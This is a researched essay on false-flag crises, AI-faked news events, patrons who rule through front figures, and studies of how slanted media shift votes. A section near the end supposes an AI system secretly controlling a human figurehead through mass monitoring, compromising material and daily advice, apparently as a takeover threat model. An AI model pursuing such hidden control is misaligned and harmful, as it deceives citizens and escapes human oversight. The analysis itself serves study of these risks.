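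Putin's rise in the polls did not depend on who planted the explosives, because most voters believed Chechens had done it and reacted to that belief. If the FSB did it, this was the most successful staged crisis on record. If not, the Kremlin used an atrocity to promote a candidate it had chosen a month earlier. Even proof of the state's guilt might have changed less than one would expect. Sergei Kovalev, who led the unofficial inquiry, said he had met people who were convinced the state was guilty and still voted for Putin, because they thought real rulers could do anything, including commit crimes.

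### Do leaders in trouble start conflicts?

Individual cases cannot show whether leaders commonly provoke conflicts to stay in office, and studies that compare many leaders over time disagree. Charles Ostrom and Brian Job found in 1986 that domestic politics strongly influenced American presidents' decisions to use force short of war. In 1996, James Meernik and Peter Waterman found little evidence of such a link. Giacomo Chiozza and Hein Goemans, in *Peace through Insecurity* (2003), studied leaders worldwide over much of the twentieth century and found that they became less likely to start a crisis as their risk of losing office rose.

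That is the opposite of what the gambling model predicts. One explanation is that another failure could remove a weak leader from power. In April 1982 Argentina's military government, which faced protests and an economic crisis, seized the Falkland Islands from Britain. It surrendered ten weeks later, and its president lost power within days. Historians still dispute whether he acted because of the trouble at home. Rival states may also avoid quarrels with a leader who looks eager for one, so fewer opportunities arise when the leader most wants them.

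These studies apply only partly here because they count open conflicts between states rather than secret plots. They also examine sitting leaders rather than people who hold power through a front figure and could leave that figure to take the blame.

### The warnings before the invasion of Ukraine

In early February 2022 American officials announced that Russia was planning to fake a Ukrainian attack as a pretext for invasion. They described a graphic video with corpses and with actors playing mourners. The Conversation explained at the time that the announcement was meant to weaken the film's emotional power before anyone saw it. The officials offered no evidence, and reporters challenged them, partly because the American military had recently called a drone strike in Kabul "righteous" when it had killed an innocent man and members of his family.

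Separatists backed by Russia did publish dubious material later that month. Investigators found from file metadata that separatist leaders had recorded an "emergency" appeal to evacuate civilians two days before releasing it. Russia invaded anyway on 24 February. The warnings probably made a pretext less useful abroad, but they could not stop a government prepared to attack without a convincing one.

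Even so, the Levada Center, an independent pollster, recorded a rise in Putin's approval from 71% in February to 83% in March, though some Russians may have been afraid to answer honestly in wartime. Before the invasion, The Conversation cited surveys in which most Russians opposed it. It also argued that false-flag attacks were becoming less worthwhile, because satellite images and amateur investigators make them easier to expose, cynical citizens may suspect their own leaders, and a government can get much of the same benefit by vaguely alleging a "provocation".

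### Events invented with AI

Someone can fabricate an event without staging it, and AI has made the images cheap to produce. In the recent cases, people usually identified the fakes quickly, but by then the fakes had spread or caused disruption.

In December 2025, after a small earthquake in north-west England, an apparently AI-generated picture of a badly damaged railway bridge in Lancaster circulated online. Network Rail stopped trains to inspect the bridge, found it intact and reopened the line after about an hour and a half. The fake was easy to refute because anyone could go and look at the bridge.

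An AI-made video of a news report announced a coup in France. It drew more than 12 million views and stayed on Facebook for days after French officials asked for its removal. People in Paris could see that there had been no coup, but people farther away took longer to find out. President Emmanuel Macron said that a worried African head of state had contacted him about it.

War makes claims harder to check, because people expect destruction and often cannot reach the site. During the war between Israel and Iran in June 2025, AI-made clips showed missile damage in Israel that had never happened. Within about a week, the three most popular fakes the BBC had found passed 100 million views combined. In January 2026, when American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, AI-made pictures of his arrest spread within hours. Journalists identified one of them as AI-made the same day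 through a hidden watermark that Google's image tools add. Viewers had little reason to doubt the picture, because the capture itself was real.

None of these fakes brought a leader to power, and most do not seem to have had that purpose. They suggest that an invented catastrophe in a city would be a weak basis for a political career, because too many residents would know it had not happened. A controller would do better to invent something with few witnesses, such as a border skirmish or a foiled plot. Fake footage could also exaggerate a real crisis, or a figure's part in ending it.

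### The deceptions nobody has found

These cases are a biased sample, because a deception that worked perfectly would be recorded as a genuine event. The Allies exposed Mukden and Gleiwitz by questioning participants after defeating Japan and Germany. A regime that wins its wars and keeps its archives closed may never face such questions. Even a rejected plan can stay secret for decades. In 1962, American military chiefs proposed Operation Northwoods, a set of staged attacks to blame on Cuba, and the public learned of it only in the 1990s.

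This complicates Royce's argument that a Russian plot would have unravelled. Suppose, for illustration, that someone starts with a 30% belief that the state was responsible. If 80% of such plots came to light within 25 years, the absence of conclusive proof should reduce that belief to about 8%. If 30% did, it should fall only to about 23%. Nobody knows the true rate, because undiscovered plots can't be counted. The rate is lower when a state obstructs inquiries.

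People can also mistake real crises for staged ones. They often infer that a leader caused a crisis because the leader gained from it, which is how some came to believe, against all the evidence, that George W. Bush's government organised the attacks of September 2001. The known cases also leave out plots that failed early or staged an event that the public ignored. They therefore cannot show how often staging works, and neither would a long list of leaders who benefited from crises.

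## Front figures in hybrid regimes

A controller who gets a chosen figure into office still has to control that figure afterwards. Most evidence on how patrons do this comes from hybrid regimes, where rulers need elections but can tilt them enough to make a little-known official president.

### Elections that are real but unfair

Steven Levitsky and Lucan Way called this kind of system "competitive authoritarianism" in a 2002 essay in the Journal of Democracy. People in such a country see democratic institutions as the main route to power, but the government breaks the rules too often for the country to meet the minimum standards for democracy. Opposition parties can campaign and sometimes win, as in Hungary, where Viktor Orbán lost power in April 2026 after 16 years. Much of the cheating happens before polling day. Democracy Paradox's *Steven Levitsky and Lucan Way* (2020) quotes their argument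 that incumbents win "in the weeks and months prior to the actual vote", by depriving opponents of resources, buying some of them off and repressing others.

Levitsky and Way (2020) argue in *The New Competitive Authoritarianism* that real competition survives because many autocrats lack the organisation and coercive power to end it, and because no alternative to multiparty elections has much legitimacy anywhere in the world. The second reason explains why a ruler who could simply appoint a successor would still want that successor to win a vote.

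*Patronal Politics* (2015), the political scientist Henry Hale's study mainly of the former Soviet Union, argues that people there get ahead more through chains of personal acquaintance, in which patrons reward and punish individuals, than through impersonal rules or parties with programmes. Officials and business owners need to belong to the network of whoever will hold power next, because they may lose their jobs or property if they back the wrong side. When the constitution provides for one strong president, they know whom to gather around. But when officials expect an unpopular president to leave soon, they start looking for the next patron, and the president can lose control well before the term ends. Public support therefore matters even where the count is unfair, because it helps officials guess who will win.

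A ruler in such a system may have several reasons to govern through someone else. The most obvious is a term limit. Staying on in defiance of the constitution would openly break the rules that justify the ruler's power, violating the first of Beetham's conditions, whereas a handover appears to respect those rules. A patron who holds no office also does not have to answer questions in parliament, and can blame a failure on the prime minister and find another. A new leader may win back voters who are tired of the ruler but not of the ruler's policies.

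### Putin lends out the presidency

The Russian constitution barred Vladimir Putin from a third consecutive term in 2008. He made his two possible successors, Dmitry Medvedev and Sergei Ivanov, first deputy prime ministers. State television covered both heavily, and Medvedev ran popular spending programmes on health and housing. In December 2007 Putin endorsed Medvedev, who had never stood for election. The next day Medvedev said he would make Putin prime minister, and in March 2008 he won about 70% of the vote.

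As president, Medvedev had the legal power to dismiss Putin as prime minister, so Putin was taking a risk. But Putin led United Russia, which held 315 of the 450 seats in the lower house of parliament, and his old colleagues still ran the security services. He was also usually the more popular of the two. Medvedev used his office to remove the mayor of Moscow in 2010, and in 2011 he publicly rebuked Putin for comparing the Western intervention in Libya to a crusade. But he never built a following that could have kept him in power.

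One possible reason follows from Hale's argument. Putin could legally return to the presidency in 2012, and officials had to guess whether he would. Suppose each official wants only to be on the winning side. If they think Putin has a 60% chance of returning, they all stay loyal to him, but if that chance falls to 40%, they all switch to Medvedev, which makes Medvedev's victory much more likely. A modest change in expectations can thus make one man's power collapse suddenly, so Putin had good reason to keep people uncertain about his return.

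In September 2011 Medvedev proposed that Putin take the presidency back, and Putin said the two had agreed on this years earlier. In December, fraud in the parliamentary election set off large protests. Many protesters also resented learning that their last presidential vote had apparently been a formality. Putin still won the presidential election in March 2012, with about 64% of the vote, and Medvedev became prime minister.

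Medvedev was a front figure whose patron, Putin, was publicly known. In Levada Center polls, more Russians usually named Putin than Medvedev as the person with real power, though many thought the two shared it. Voters in 2008 had some idea of what they were choosing, so they came closer to consenting to the patron than people who don't know a controller exists.

### Georgia's replaceable prime ministers

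Bidzina Ivanishvili made his fortune in Russia, and in 2012 it was worth more than a third of Georgia's annual output. That year he founded the Georgian Dream coalition, beat the governing party and became prime minister. He resigned after 13 months, and Irakli Garibashvili, 31, succeeded him. Garibashvili had spent most of his career in Ivanishvili's companies and charity, and had been interior minister for a year.

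Four people held the office in the following decade, one of them twice. The second, Giorgi Kvirikashvili, had once run Ivanishvili's bank. He resigned in 2018, citing disagreements with Ivanishvili, who had just returned as party chairman. Ivanishvili left politics again in 2021 and came back as "honorary chairman" at the end of 2023, shortly before Irakli Kobakhidze became prime minister. For much of this time Ivanishvili had no public post, and his allies denied that he was in charge.

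In Georgia, Bidzina Ivanishvili picked prime ministers who owed him their careers, and his party's majority in parliament could remove any of them. He kept power even when he lost a prime minister. Giorgi Gakharia resigned in 2021 over plans to arrest an opposition leader and founded his own party, but it won only about 8% of the vote in 2024. Even Irakli Garibashvili's long service did not protect him. After he left office, prosecutors charged him with money laundering, and in January 2026 a court sentenced him to five years in prison.

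Ivanishvili had less success with a president. He chose Giorgi Margvelashvili, a little-known academic and education minister, who won the 2013 presidential election easily. They fell out within months. Margvelashvili had been elected to a fixed term, so the party could not easily dismiss him, and he later vetoed several of its laws. The break did Ivanishvili little harm because constitutional changes had just moved most of the president's powers to the prime minister. Margvelashvili and the prime minister Ivanishvili chose that same year had the same patron but behaved differently, which suggests that the terms of an office affect obedience, although the two men may also have differed in character.

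### Parties invented to lose

In *Virtual Politics* (2005), Andrew Wilson describes how "political technologists", hired consultants in Russia, Ukraine and neighbouring states, invented parties and candidates. Most were never meant to govern. Some had names similar to a real party's, to confuse its voters. In Ukraine's 2004 presidential election, the authorities' consultants ran minor candidates who posed as extreme nationalist supporters of the opposition candidate, Viktor Yushchenko, to scare moderate voters away from him.

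Inventing a successful party proved harder. In Ukraine's 2002 parliamentary election, two heavily advertised projects, Women for the Future and the Winter Crop Generation, each won about 2% of the vote, below the 4% needed for party-list seats. Russia's Rodina ("Motherland"), which the Kremlin helped set up in 2003 to take nationalist and left-wing votes from the Communists, won 9% within months. Then one of its leaders ran for president against Putin, and another grew critical of the government. The authorities kept Rodina off the ballot in several regional elections, and it merged into a more obedient party in 2006.

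Wilson thought such methods needed a powerful and amoral elite, a passive electorate, control of information and no strong outside source of comparison. Ukraine stopped meeting these conditions in late 2004, when mass protests overturned a fraudulent result and Yushchenko won the repeat vote. AI could produce an invented party's slogans and apparent supporters for very little money. But the party would still need real people as candidates, and they may start to believe in the roles they were given, as Rodina's leaders did.

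### What Montesinos paid

The most detailed accounts of how someone kept a front figure in power come from Peru. McMillan and Zoido (2004) write in *How to Subvert Democracy* that the head of the secret police, Vladimiro Montesinos, ran the country in the 1990s in the name of President Alberto Fujimori. Fujimori was a political novice with no party organisation when he won in 1990. Montesinos's biographers say he used to boast that the president was "completely malleable". But Montesinos sold influence, so his boast is poor evidence, and Fujimori had support of his own. Inflation fell from 7,540% in 1990 to 10.5% in 1995, and in 1992 the government captured the leader of the Shining Path, a violent Maoist insurgency. The two men may have been more like partners than patron and puppet.

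Montesinos kept records. He demanded receipts for bribes, made people sign contracts and secretly filmed many of the meetings, which gave him proof of everyone else's guilt. McMillan and Zoido used these documents to compare what he paid different people between 1998 and 2000, when his main aim was a third term for Fujimori:

| Who took the money | Typical bribe per month |
|---|---|
| Members of Congress | $5,000 to $20,000 |
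| Ordinary judges | $2,500 to $10,000 |
| Supreme Court judges | about $25,000 |
| Judges on the National Elections Board | $45,000 to $50,000 |
| Channel 2 (television) | $500,000 |
| Channel 4 (television, the largest audience) | $1.5 million |

Montesinos typically paid a television owner about a hundred times as much as a politician. He bought a majority in Congress for less than $400,000 a month, roughly a quarter of what he paid Channel 4 alone. In exchange for payment, Channel 2 let him review each day's news before broadcast and promised to show nothing about candidates without his written approval. The popular tabloids sold coverage by the piece, and one charged $3,000 to $4,000 for a front-page headline.

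McMillan and Zoido conclude that Montesinos feared television more than any other check on his power. They accept that the channel owners' bribes were larger than the judges' partly because the owners were richer and a few thousand dollars would have meant little to them. But they point out that the channels were deeply in debt, which should have made their owners cheaper to bribe.

Bargaining power probably better explains why Montesinos paid television channels more than legislators. Fujimori's party had 51 of the 120 seats in Congress after the 2000 election and needed ten more for a majority. Montesinos paid twelve members to change sides and another five to stay in their own parties as informants. He could choose among 69 opposition members, so none could demand a very large bribe. But he needed every widely watched television channel, and a single one that refused could expose him.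 Closing a channel also risked a backlash. The owner of Channel 2, Baruch Ivcher, said he had turned down $19 million for control of its news. After the channel reported on torture and on Montesinos's income, the government took away Ivcher's citizenship, and with it his right to own the station. Demonstrations in Lima and condemnation from abroad followed.

The other explanation is that television can help people protest together, because millions of viewers hear the news at once and each knows that the others have heard it. Newspapers that stayed honest, such as *La República* and *El Comercio*, kept criticising the government, but their readers were relatively few and mostly well off.

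The prices Montesinos paid reflect how dangerous he thought each check on the government was and how easily he could replace each seller. He could have misjudged the danger, but his fall provides further evidence about it. In September 2000, Channel N showed one of his films, in which he paid an opposition congressman to switch parties. Channel N was a cable station with an audience in the tens of thousands, and the only one he had not bought. The government had won an election less than four months before the broadcast. Fujimori soon fled to Japan and resigned by fax, and Montesinos fled too.

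Still, television could not have worked as a safeguard by itself. McMillan and Zoido argue that the checks depend on one another, so if one is weak, all of them are. A compliant judge had approved the seizure of Ivcher's channel, and the bribed media would have smeared any honest judge who spoke out.

### Figures who broke free

In three countries, a patron handed the presidency to a trusted colleague and lost control:

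| Patron and figure | How the figure rose | What the patron kept | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| José Eduardo dos Santos and João Lourenço, Angola | Defence minister; won the 2017 election as the ruling party's candidate | The party leadership; a daughter at the state oil company and a son at the sovereign wealth fund | Lourenço dismissed both children within four months and took over the party in 2018 |
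| Rafael Correa and Lenín Moreno, Ecuador | Former vice-president; won narrowly in 2017 with Correa's backing | An ally as vice-president, loyal legislators and a plan to run again in 2021 | Moreno sidelined the vice-president, then won a 2018 referendum that barred Correa's return |
| Nursultan Nazarbayev and Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, Kazakhstan | Speaker of the Senate; succeeded when Nazarbayev resigned in 2019, then won an election | The party leadership, a lifelong chair of the Security Council and a veto over many appointments | Tokayev took over the council during unrest in January 2022, and a referendum that June ended Nazarbayev's privileges |

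All three patrons had prepared carefully. Before leaving office, dos Santos even had parliament pass a law protecting the heads of the army, police and intelligence services from dismissal. Lourenço still replaced the police chief and the head of military intelligence within two months of taking office. A legal guarantee offers little protection when the person it restrains appoints the officials who must enforce it.

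Tokayev waited much longer. On the day he was sworn in, he proposed renaming the capital after Nazarbayev, and for almost three years he seemed content to share power. Then protests over fuel prices turned violent, and crowds chanted against Nazarbayev. Tokayev called in Russian-led troops and had the head of the security service, a Nazarbayev ally, arrested for treason. A crisis that threatens the patron can therefore free the front figure. This is a serious risk for a controller who uses crises to make a figure look capable, because the public and the security forces turn to the person in office for decisions.

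The deeper difficulty is that the public's belief in the ruler's right to rule attaches to the front figure. The better a patron does at winning acceptance for the figure, the less the figure needs the patron. Breaking away can itself be popular. Lourenço and Moreno both campaigned against corruption under the men who had promoted them, and the patrons' own conduct gave them plenty of material. An unpopular or incompetent figure would be easier to control, but might lose the next election. (The gain in popularity does not have to last, either. Moreno's approval had collapsed by the end of his term, but Correa by then had a criminal conviction and was living in Belgium.)

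The obedient figures held weaker positions than those who broke with their patrons. Georgian prime ministers could lose office in a day, and Medvedev's patron was head of government. Lourenço, Moreno and Tokayev were strong presidents whose patrons had left the executive. This pattern rests on a handful of well-known cases, and breaks attract more attention than obedience. Some loyal front figures may never have been identified. Still, the pattern suggests that a patron keeps control through the power to remove the figure, and that gratitude and honorary titles are poor substitutes. Japan's control of Puyi in Manchuria fits this pattern because the Japanese army occupied the territory.

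### Which tools would an AI controller have?

Information is the patron's tool that would best suit an AI system. Montesinos tapped the telephones of friends and enemies, kept 25 screens in his office showing live pictures from hidden cameras, and had staff transcribe the news around the clock to check that the channels were keeping their promises. An AI system could monitor thousands of outlets this way. It would also need far fewer accomplices than the 1,600 or more people in his network, any of whom might have talked. If it advised the figure every day, like the system behind Kastner's figurehead president, it might detect a planned break before anyone else.

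Some of Montesinos's methods for enforcing bargains would carry over too. He paid bribes monthly so that people would lose future income if they defected, and he collected films of officials in a brothel. A company could make similar payments, and an AI could gather compromising material. But Montesinos and the people he bribed could each ruin the other, which kept both sides quiet. An AI system cannot go to prison, so its threats to expose people might be more believable, though the people who run it would still have a lot to lose.

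An AI controller would lack a recognised position from which to remove the figure. Putin could serve as prime minister and Ivanishvili could lead a party, but an AI system can lawfully do neither. A company head could do either, but only by becoming visible. Secrecy also makes Hale's mechanism harder to use. Officials stayed loyal to Putin in 2008 because they all knew who he was and thought he might return. Officials cannot rally around a patron they have never heard of, so a hidden controller would have to influence each of them separately or work through a human ally, who might become a rival.

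The figure would command the police and the regulators. Ivcher lost his television station to the government it had offended. Within about a year of Putin's election, Boris Berezovsky gave up his stake in the Russian channel that had helped Putin rise. A president who wanted to get rid of an AI company could revoke its contracts, nationalise it or send officers to its data centres. These powers give the figure the advantage as long as the state can function without the company's systems. If ministries and police forces already depended on those systems, as in the gradual loss of human control that Kulveit and colleagues describe, a president might find it very hard to take any of these steps.

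### Diella, an AI in front of people

Albania has tried the reverse, putting an AI in public view while people make the decisions behind it. Diella was a chatbot that helped citizens find services on a government website until September 2025, when Prime Minister Edi Rama presented it as the world's first AI minister. Rama said it would make public tenders "100% incorruptible", an attractive promise in a country with a long history of corruption.

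Albania's AI avatar Diella was not legally a minister. *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (DW, 2025) reported that the constitution requires ministers to be natural persons and that the presidential decree on the new cabinet did not list Diella. The decree made Rama responsible for setting up and running the "virtual minister". When he played a video of the avatar in parliament, its script included the argument that the constitution "doesn't speak of chromosomes, of flesh or blood" (Semini, 2025, *Albania's AI-generated minister addresses parliament*). Opposition members, who already disputed the result of that year's election, banged on desks, and the session ended after 25 minutes. Artan Fuga, a professor of communications, told DW that the avatar had distracted the opposition, which spent its time on Diella instead of on the government's legitimacy.

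The virtual minister has the face of the actor Anila Bisha. According to her court filing, she agreed in December 2024 to lend her image and voice to the website's assistant for one year. She told Shehu (2026), in *World's first virtual minister in court in Albania*, that she had sometimes feared what her double would say. She sued for €1 million, and the government rejected her claim.

There is little sign that Diella decides anything. An IT expert told Shehu in February 2026 that there was no public evidence of an autonomous decision-maker. In August 2026, the government had still not fully explained how tenders would be overseen. In later Albanian coverage, the avatar mostly explains and assists. 24 Orë's *Më pak burokraci* describes a video message in which Diella presents a new system of centralised procurement. In Gazeta Telegraf's *Diella ju ndihmon hap pas hapi* (2026), Rama promises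 that Diella will help people find services and fill in forms.

The agency that built Diella is the subject of a corruption case. A court put senior officials under house arrest in December 2025. Prosecutors accuse the agency's director and deputy director of rigging tenders for a criminal group, and IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026) mentions alleged kickbacks of cash hidden in wine boxes. By August the two officials had been charged but not indicted, and the suspect tenders did not include Diella's development. Later that month, police arrested a businessman whom prosecutors call a central figure in the group, according to Tirana Times' *Was a Key National Security Institution Penetrated by Organized Crime?* (2026). Tirana Times also noted that the agency is under the prime minister's authority.

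Diella cannot dismiss or prosecute Rama, so an avatar spares a patron the problem that defeated dos Santos and Correa. It has no power of its own, but everyone knows who controls it, which limits its use as a front. Deniability would become a more serious concern if the system began to score bids. Whoever chose its data and criteria could then favour a company while the public saw an impartial machine, and a losing bidder would need access to the system's records to prove the favouritism. The government says Diella's decisions will be open to audit, but this would help only if the auditors did not answer to the prime minister.

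## Natural experiments on media control and votes

The bribes Vladimiro Montesinos paid in Peru suggest how much he feared television, but not how many votes a channel can change. Researchers have estimated this with natural experiments, which use an accident of geography or timing in place of random assignment.

### The trouble with comparing viewers and non-viewers

Comparing people who watch a channel with people who don't can't show whether the channel changed their politics, because people choose what to watch. In an American survey from 2000 and 2001, 37.5% of people who had watched Fox News in the past week called themselves Republicans, against 26.2% of everyone else. Fox News may have converted some of them, but Republicans may also have been keener to watch it. DellaVigna and Kaplan (2007), in *The Fox News Effect*, found a similar pattern among viewers of CNN, even though CNN is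 well to the left of Fox News, so Republicans may have watched more cable news in general.

Researchers therefore look for something that changes what people can watch but has nothing to do with their politics. A hill may block a signal to one town but not the next, or a cable company may have room for a new channel in only one place. If the towns are otherwise alike, a later difference in their votes is probably due to the channel. Researchers can check whether the towns were alike by comparing how they voted before the channel existed.

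This method compares whole towns, including residents who never watch the channel, so a small difference between towns can reflect a large effect on those who do.

### The persuasion rate

The persuasion rate adjusts for the size of the audience. It is the share of people reached by a message, and not already convinced, whom it changes:

persuasion rate = change in vote share ÷ (change in exposure × share not already convinced)

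Suppose a channel raises exposure by 20 percentage points and its favoured party's vote by 1 point, and 45% of people would have voted for that party anyway. The extra people exposed who could be converted make up 11% of the population (20 × 0.55). The channel converted 1% of the population, so its persuasion rate is about 9% (1 ÷ 11).

The estimated persuasion rate depends heavily on who counts as exposed. In one of DellaVigna and Kaplan's comparisons, cable access to Fox News raised the Republican vote share by 0.69 points. It also raised the channel's audience by about 8.6 points if the audience includes everyone who recalled watching in the past week, but by 2.5 points if it includes only people who watched for at least half an hour at a time. The broader definition gives a persuasion rate of 8% and the narrower one gives 28%, because the same gain in votes is attributed to fewer viewers.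 The corresponding rates in their other main comparison are 3% and 12%.

These rates also account for turnout. Only 56% of adults voted, so it took fewer converts to shift the vote share by a given amount than if everyone had voted. Without this adjustment, the 8% would be about 15%.

DellaVigna and Kaplan calculated comparable rates for other kinds of persuasion. Door-to-door canvassers got 12% to 26% of the non-voters they reached to vote, and a free subscription to the *Washington Post* had a persuasion rate of 11% in favour of the Democrats. A slanted news channel is probably no more persuasive per person than these methods, but it reaches far more people.

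### One slanted channel among many

Fox News launched in October 1996 and had to persuade cable companies one at a time to carry it, often in place of another channel. By November 2000 it was available on cable in about a fifth of the 9,256 towns that DellaVigna and Kaplan studied. The Republican share of the presidential vote rose by 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points more in those towns than in similar towns without it. Republican vote shares in the two groups had not been diverging in the elections before Fox News existed.

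About 35% of households could receive the channel, so the national effect was only 0.15 to 0.2 points, or roughly 200,000 votes. That would not change the result of most elections, but George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes.

Fox News also raised the Republican vote for the Senate by about 0.7 points, even though it hardly covered most of those races. The effect was not significantly larger in New York, where the channel gave heavy coverage to Hillary Clinton's race against Rick Lazio. The channel seems to have moved people towards the Republican Party in general. That would help a controller whose chosen figure already had the party's nomination, but would not help the figure beat rivals inside the party.

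Some of the gain came from higher turnout rather than from Democrats switching sides. In a later chapter, *The Political Impact of Media Bias*, DellaVigna and Kaplan estimated the effect on non-voters separately. In their main calculation, they estimated that Fox News persuaded 4% to 8% of its audience.

The study's main weakness is its record of which towns had the channel. Martin and Yurukoglu (2017), in *Bias in Cable News*, found that nearly 40% of the places in the comparison group could in fact get Fox News on cable. With better data, the estimate falls to between 0.26 and 0.36 points. (Errors of this kind usually hide part of an effect, so it is a little surprising that the corrected figure is lower.)

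By the later 2000s almost every cable system carried Fox News, so researchers could no longer compare towns with and without it. Martin and Yurukoglu used its position in the channel list instead. People watch a channel more if it comes early in the list, and Fox News's position often depended on which number was free when the local system added it. A typical difference in position added about 2.5 minutes of viewing a week, which raised the Republican vote by 0.3 points among people whose viewing depended on the position. The same amount of extra time with MSNBC, a rival channel that later moved to the left, had no measurable effect.

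Fox News's position in the local cable lineup did not predict how counties had voted in 1996. It also did not predict Fox News viewing among local satellite subscribers, whose channel list was the same nationwide. These results suggest that cable companies were not giving Fox News better positions in conservative areas.

Martin and Yurukoglu then built a model in which viewers choose what to watch and their opinions move towards the political slant of those channels. Removing Fox News from cable in this model lowers the Republican share of the presidential vote by 0.46 percentage points in 2000, 3.59 in 2004 and 6.34 in 2008. The channel's audience roughly doubled over that period and its coverage became more conservative. Yurukoglu told the American Economic Association that the effect was larger than they had expected.

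The figure for 2008 is hard to believe. John McCain won about 46% of the two-party vote that year, so the estimate implies that he would have won about 40% without Fox News, slightly less than Walter Mondale won in his landslide defeat of 1984. The estimate also extrapolates from evidence about a few minutes of viewing to the removal of a channel that the average person watched for about an hour a week. The 2000 estimate is more reliable because two different methods both produced an effect of about half a point or less.

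A social media platform can have an effect of similar size. Fujiwara, Müller and Schwarz (2024), in *The Effect of Social Media on Elections*, estimated Twitter's effect on votes by using its first surge in popularity, at a festival in Texas in 2007. Counties where more of the festival's early users lived still had more users years later. A 10% increase in a county's Twitter users lowered Donald Trump's vote share by about 0.2 percentage points in 2016 and 2020, but had little effect on elections to Congress. The researchers think that the site's mostly liberal content put moderate voters off Trump, which could happen without anyone planning it. The estimate is a poor guide to the platform's effect since Elon Musk bought it in 2022, because its content and rules have changed.

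### When voters have few other sources

The effects are much larger where voters have few other sources of news. In Russia's parliamentary election of December 1999, the state-controlled channels promoted Unity, the new pro-Putin party. NTV was the only national channel independent of the government, and about three-quarters of the population could receive it.

*Media and Political Persuasion* (Enikolopov, Petrova and Zhuravskaya, 2011) compared places with and without NTV. Where people could receive the channel, Unity's vote was about 9 percentage points lower, the main opposition parties' combined vote was about 6 points higher, and turnout was nearly 4 points lower. A survey that questioned the same people before and after the election gave similar results. NTV viewers were more likely to vote for the opposition, even after controlling for their voting intentions a month earlier.

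Unity won about 23% of the national vote. If the estimate holds for the whole country, Unity would have won about 30% without NTV and beaten the Communists, who came first with 24%. NTV's signal reached cities more easily than remote areas, and the result depends on how well the researchers adjusted for such differences, though an effect of 9 points leaves room for some error. NTV also backed Putin's rivals, so the study measures the effect of adding a second partisan channel to a near-monopoly.

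German radio is a rare case of the same transmitters carrying opposite political messages. In *Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany*, Adena, Enikolopov, Petrova and colleagues (2015) calculated how well each district could receive a signal. From 1929, Weimar governments broadcast political news favourable to themselves, and the Nazi vote grew more slowly where reception was good. Hitler became chancellor at the end of January 1933 and turned the broadcasts in his own favour. By the election of 5 March, about five weeks later, the effect had reversed.

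This reversal is strong evidence, because a permanent difference between places with good and bad reception should have pushed the vote in the same direction both times. Still, the Nazis were arresting and beating their opponents during those five weeks, possibly more in some districts than in others. After the election, radio helped the party recruit members. That is weaker evidence of belief, since people may join a dictatorship's ruling party to advance their careers.

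Silvio Berlusconi's coalition lost votes in Italy when his near-monopoly on television weakened. He owned the country's main private television network, and as prime minister he also had influence over the public broadcaster. Between 2008 and 2012 Italy switched to digital television, region by region, which gave viewers about ten times as many free channels. *Telecracy* (Barone, D'Acunto and Narciso, 2015) compared towns that had switched by the time of an election with towns that had not, and found that the switch cut the coalition's vote by 5.5 to 7.5 percentage points. Most of the new channels were not political, so the coalition seems to have lost votes simply because people watched less of the slanted news.

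Martin and Yurukoglu used their model of American cable news to calculate how much higher the Republican vote would be if a channel did all it could for the Republicans than if it did all it could for the Democrats. In 2008 the difference was 15.7 points for Fox News, 18.6 for CNN and 5.6 for MSNBC. One owner of all three could have moved the vote by 28.9 points.

The three separate figures add up to about 40, so joint ownership does not increase the channels' combined persuasive effect. The single owner's advantage is that all three channels push in the same direction, whereas the effects of separately owned channels may cancel out. Agent-5 has a similar advantage over social media in Kastner's scenario.

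Martin and Yurukoglu call their figures a worst case because they assume that owners care only about votes. The doubts about the model's results for 2008 also apply to these figures. Even so, the model shows that an owner's influence is limited, because viewers who dislike a channel's slant stop watching. By 2008, Fox News was already slightly further to the right than the position that would have won the Republicans the most votes. Moving towards the centre could have added about 35 minutes a week to the average person's viewing of the channel. A system that chose a different slant for each viewer could avoid much of this loss of viewers.

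### Influence without political news

Television can also prepare people to accept a politician before he enters politics. In the early 1980s Berlusconi's network, Mediaset, spread unevenly across Italy. *The Political Legacy of Entertainment TV* (Durante, Pinotti and Tesei, 2019) compared places that received it early with places that received it later. When Berlusconi first stood for election, in 1994, his party did around a percentage point better among people with early access, and the difference lasted for five elections.

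Durante and colleagues point out that propaganda cannot explain the gap, because Mediaset showed only light entertainment before 1985. The effect was concentrated among heavy viewers, mainly the very young and the elderly. People who grew up with Mediaset did worse on cognitive tests as adults and were less involved in civic life, which the researchers think made them more receptive to Berlusconi's simple, populist style.

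There is no sign that Berlusconi showed children game shows to win their votes a decade later, which would have been an unlikely plan. The study also doesn't measure any effect his channels had during the 1994 campaign, because almost everyone in Italy could watch them by then and there were no areas without access left to compare.

An entertainment programme can influence votes faster when the future candidate is its star. *The Apprentice*, which NBC began airing in 2004, presented Donald Trump as a decisive and successful boss. In *The American Viewer*, Kim and Patterson (2025) argue that it helped convince viewers he was a competent leader. People often stay on the same channel from one programme to the next, so people in places where NBC was already popular watched more of *The Apprentice*. Kim and Patterson used this habit to separate the programme's effect from its viewers' existing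 tastes, and found that Trump did better in the 2016 Republican primaries where more people had watched it.

Of these studies, this one is closest to the step in which a chosen figure comes to seem competent. The producers chose the tasks, edited the footage and gave Trump the final decision, so viewers judged his ability from events that other people had arranged. But the producers made the programme to attract an audience, and Trump was famous long before it started. The primaries also suited this kind of influence, because voters choosing between members of the same party could not decide by party loyalty.

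### Audiences that push back

The same broadcast can win over some people and drive others away. In 2014, after Russia had annexed Crimea and war had begun in eastern Ukraine, some Ukrainians near the border could still receive Russian television through an ordinary aerial. Because of terrain and distance from the transmitters, one village might have a good signal and its neighbour none. In *Electoral Effects of Biased Media*, Peisakhin and Rozenas (2018) combined detailed results from that year's presidential and parliamentary elections with their own survey. They found that Russian television substantially increased the average vote for pro-Russian candidates and parties by changing minds rather than turnout.

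The average effect of Russian television hid differences between viewers. It had its largest effect on people who already leaned towards Russia, while some people with strongly pro-Western views became less likely to vote for pro-Russian candidates. Peisakhin and Rozenas explain in *When does Russian propaganda work — and when does it backfire?* that it pushed both sides further towards the extremes. Antisemitic broadcasts on German radio after 1933 also had uneven effects. They led to more attacks on Jews and more denunciations in places with a long history of antisemitism, but to fewer in places with little such history.

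Whether slanted media help or hurt a candidate therefore depends on the mix of the audience. Suppose a channel gains a candidate 6 points among the friendly two-thirds of voters and loses 3 points among the hostile third. The candidate gains 3 points overall. If only a third of voters are friendly and two-thirds are hostile, the candidate gains nothing.

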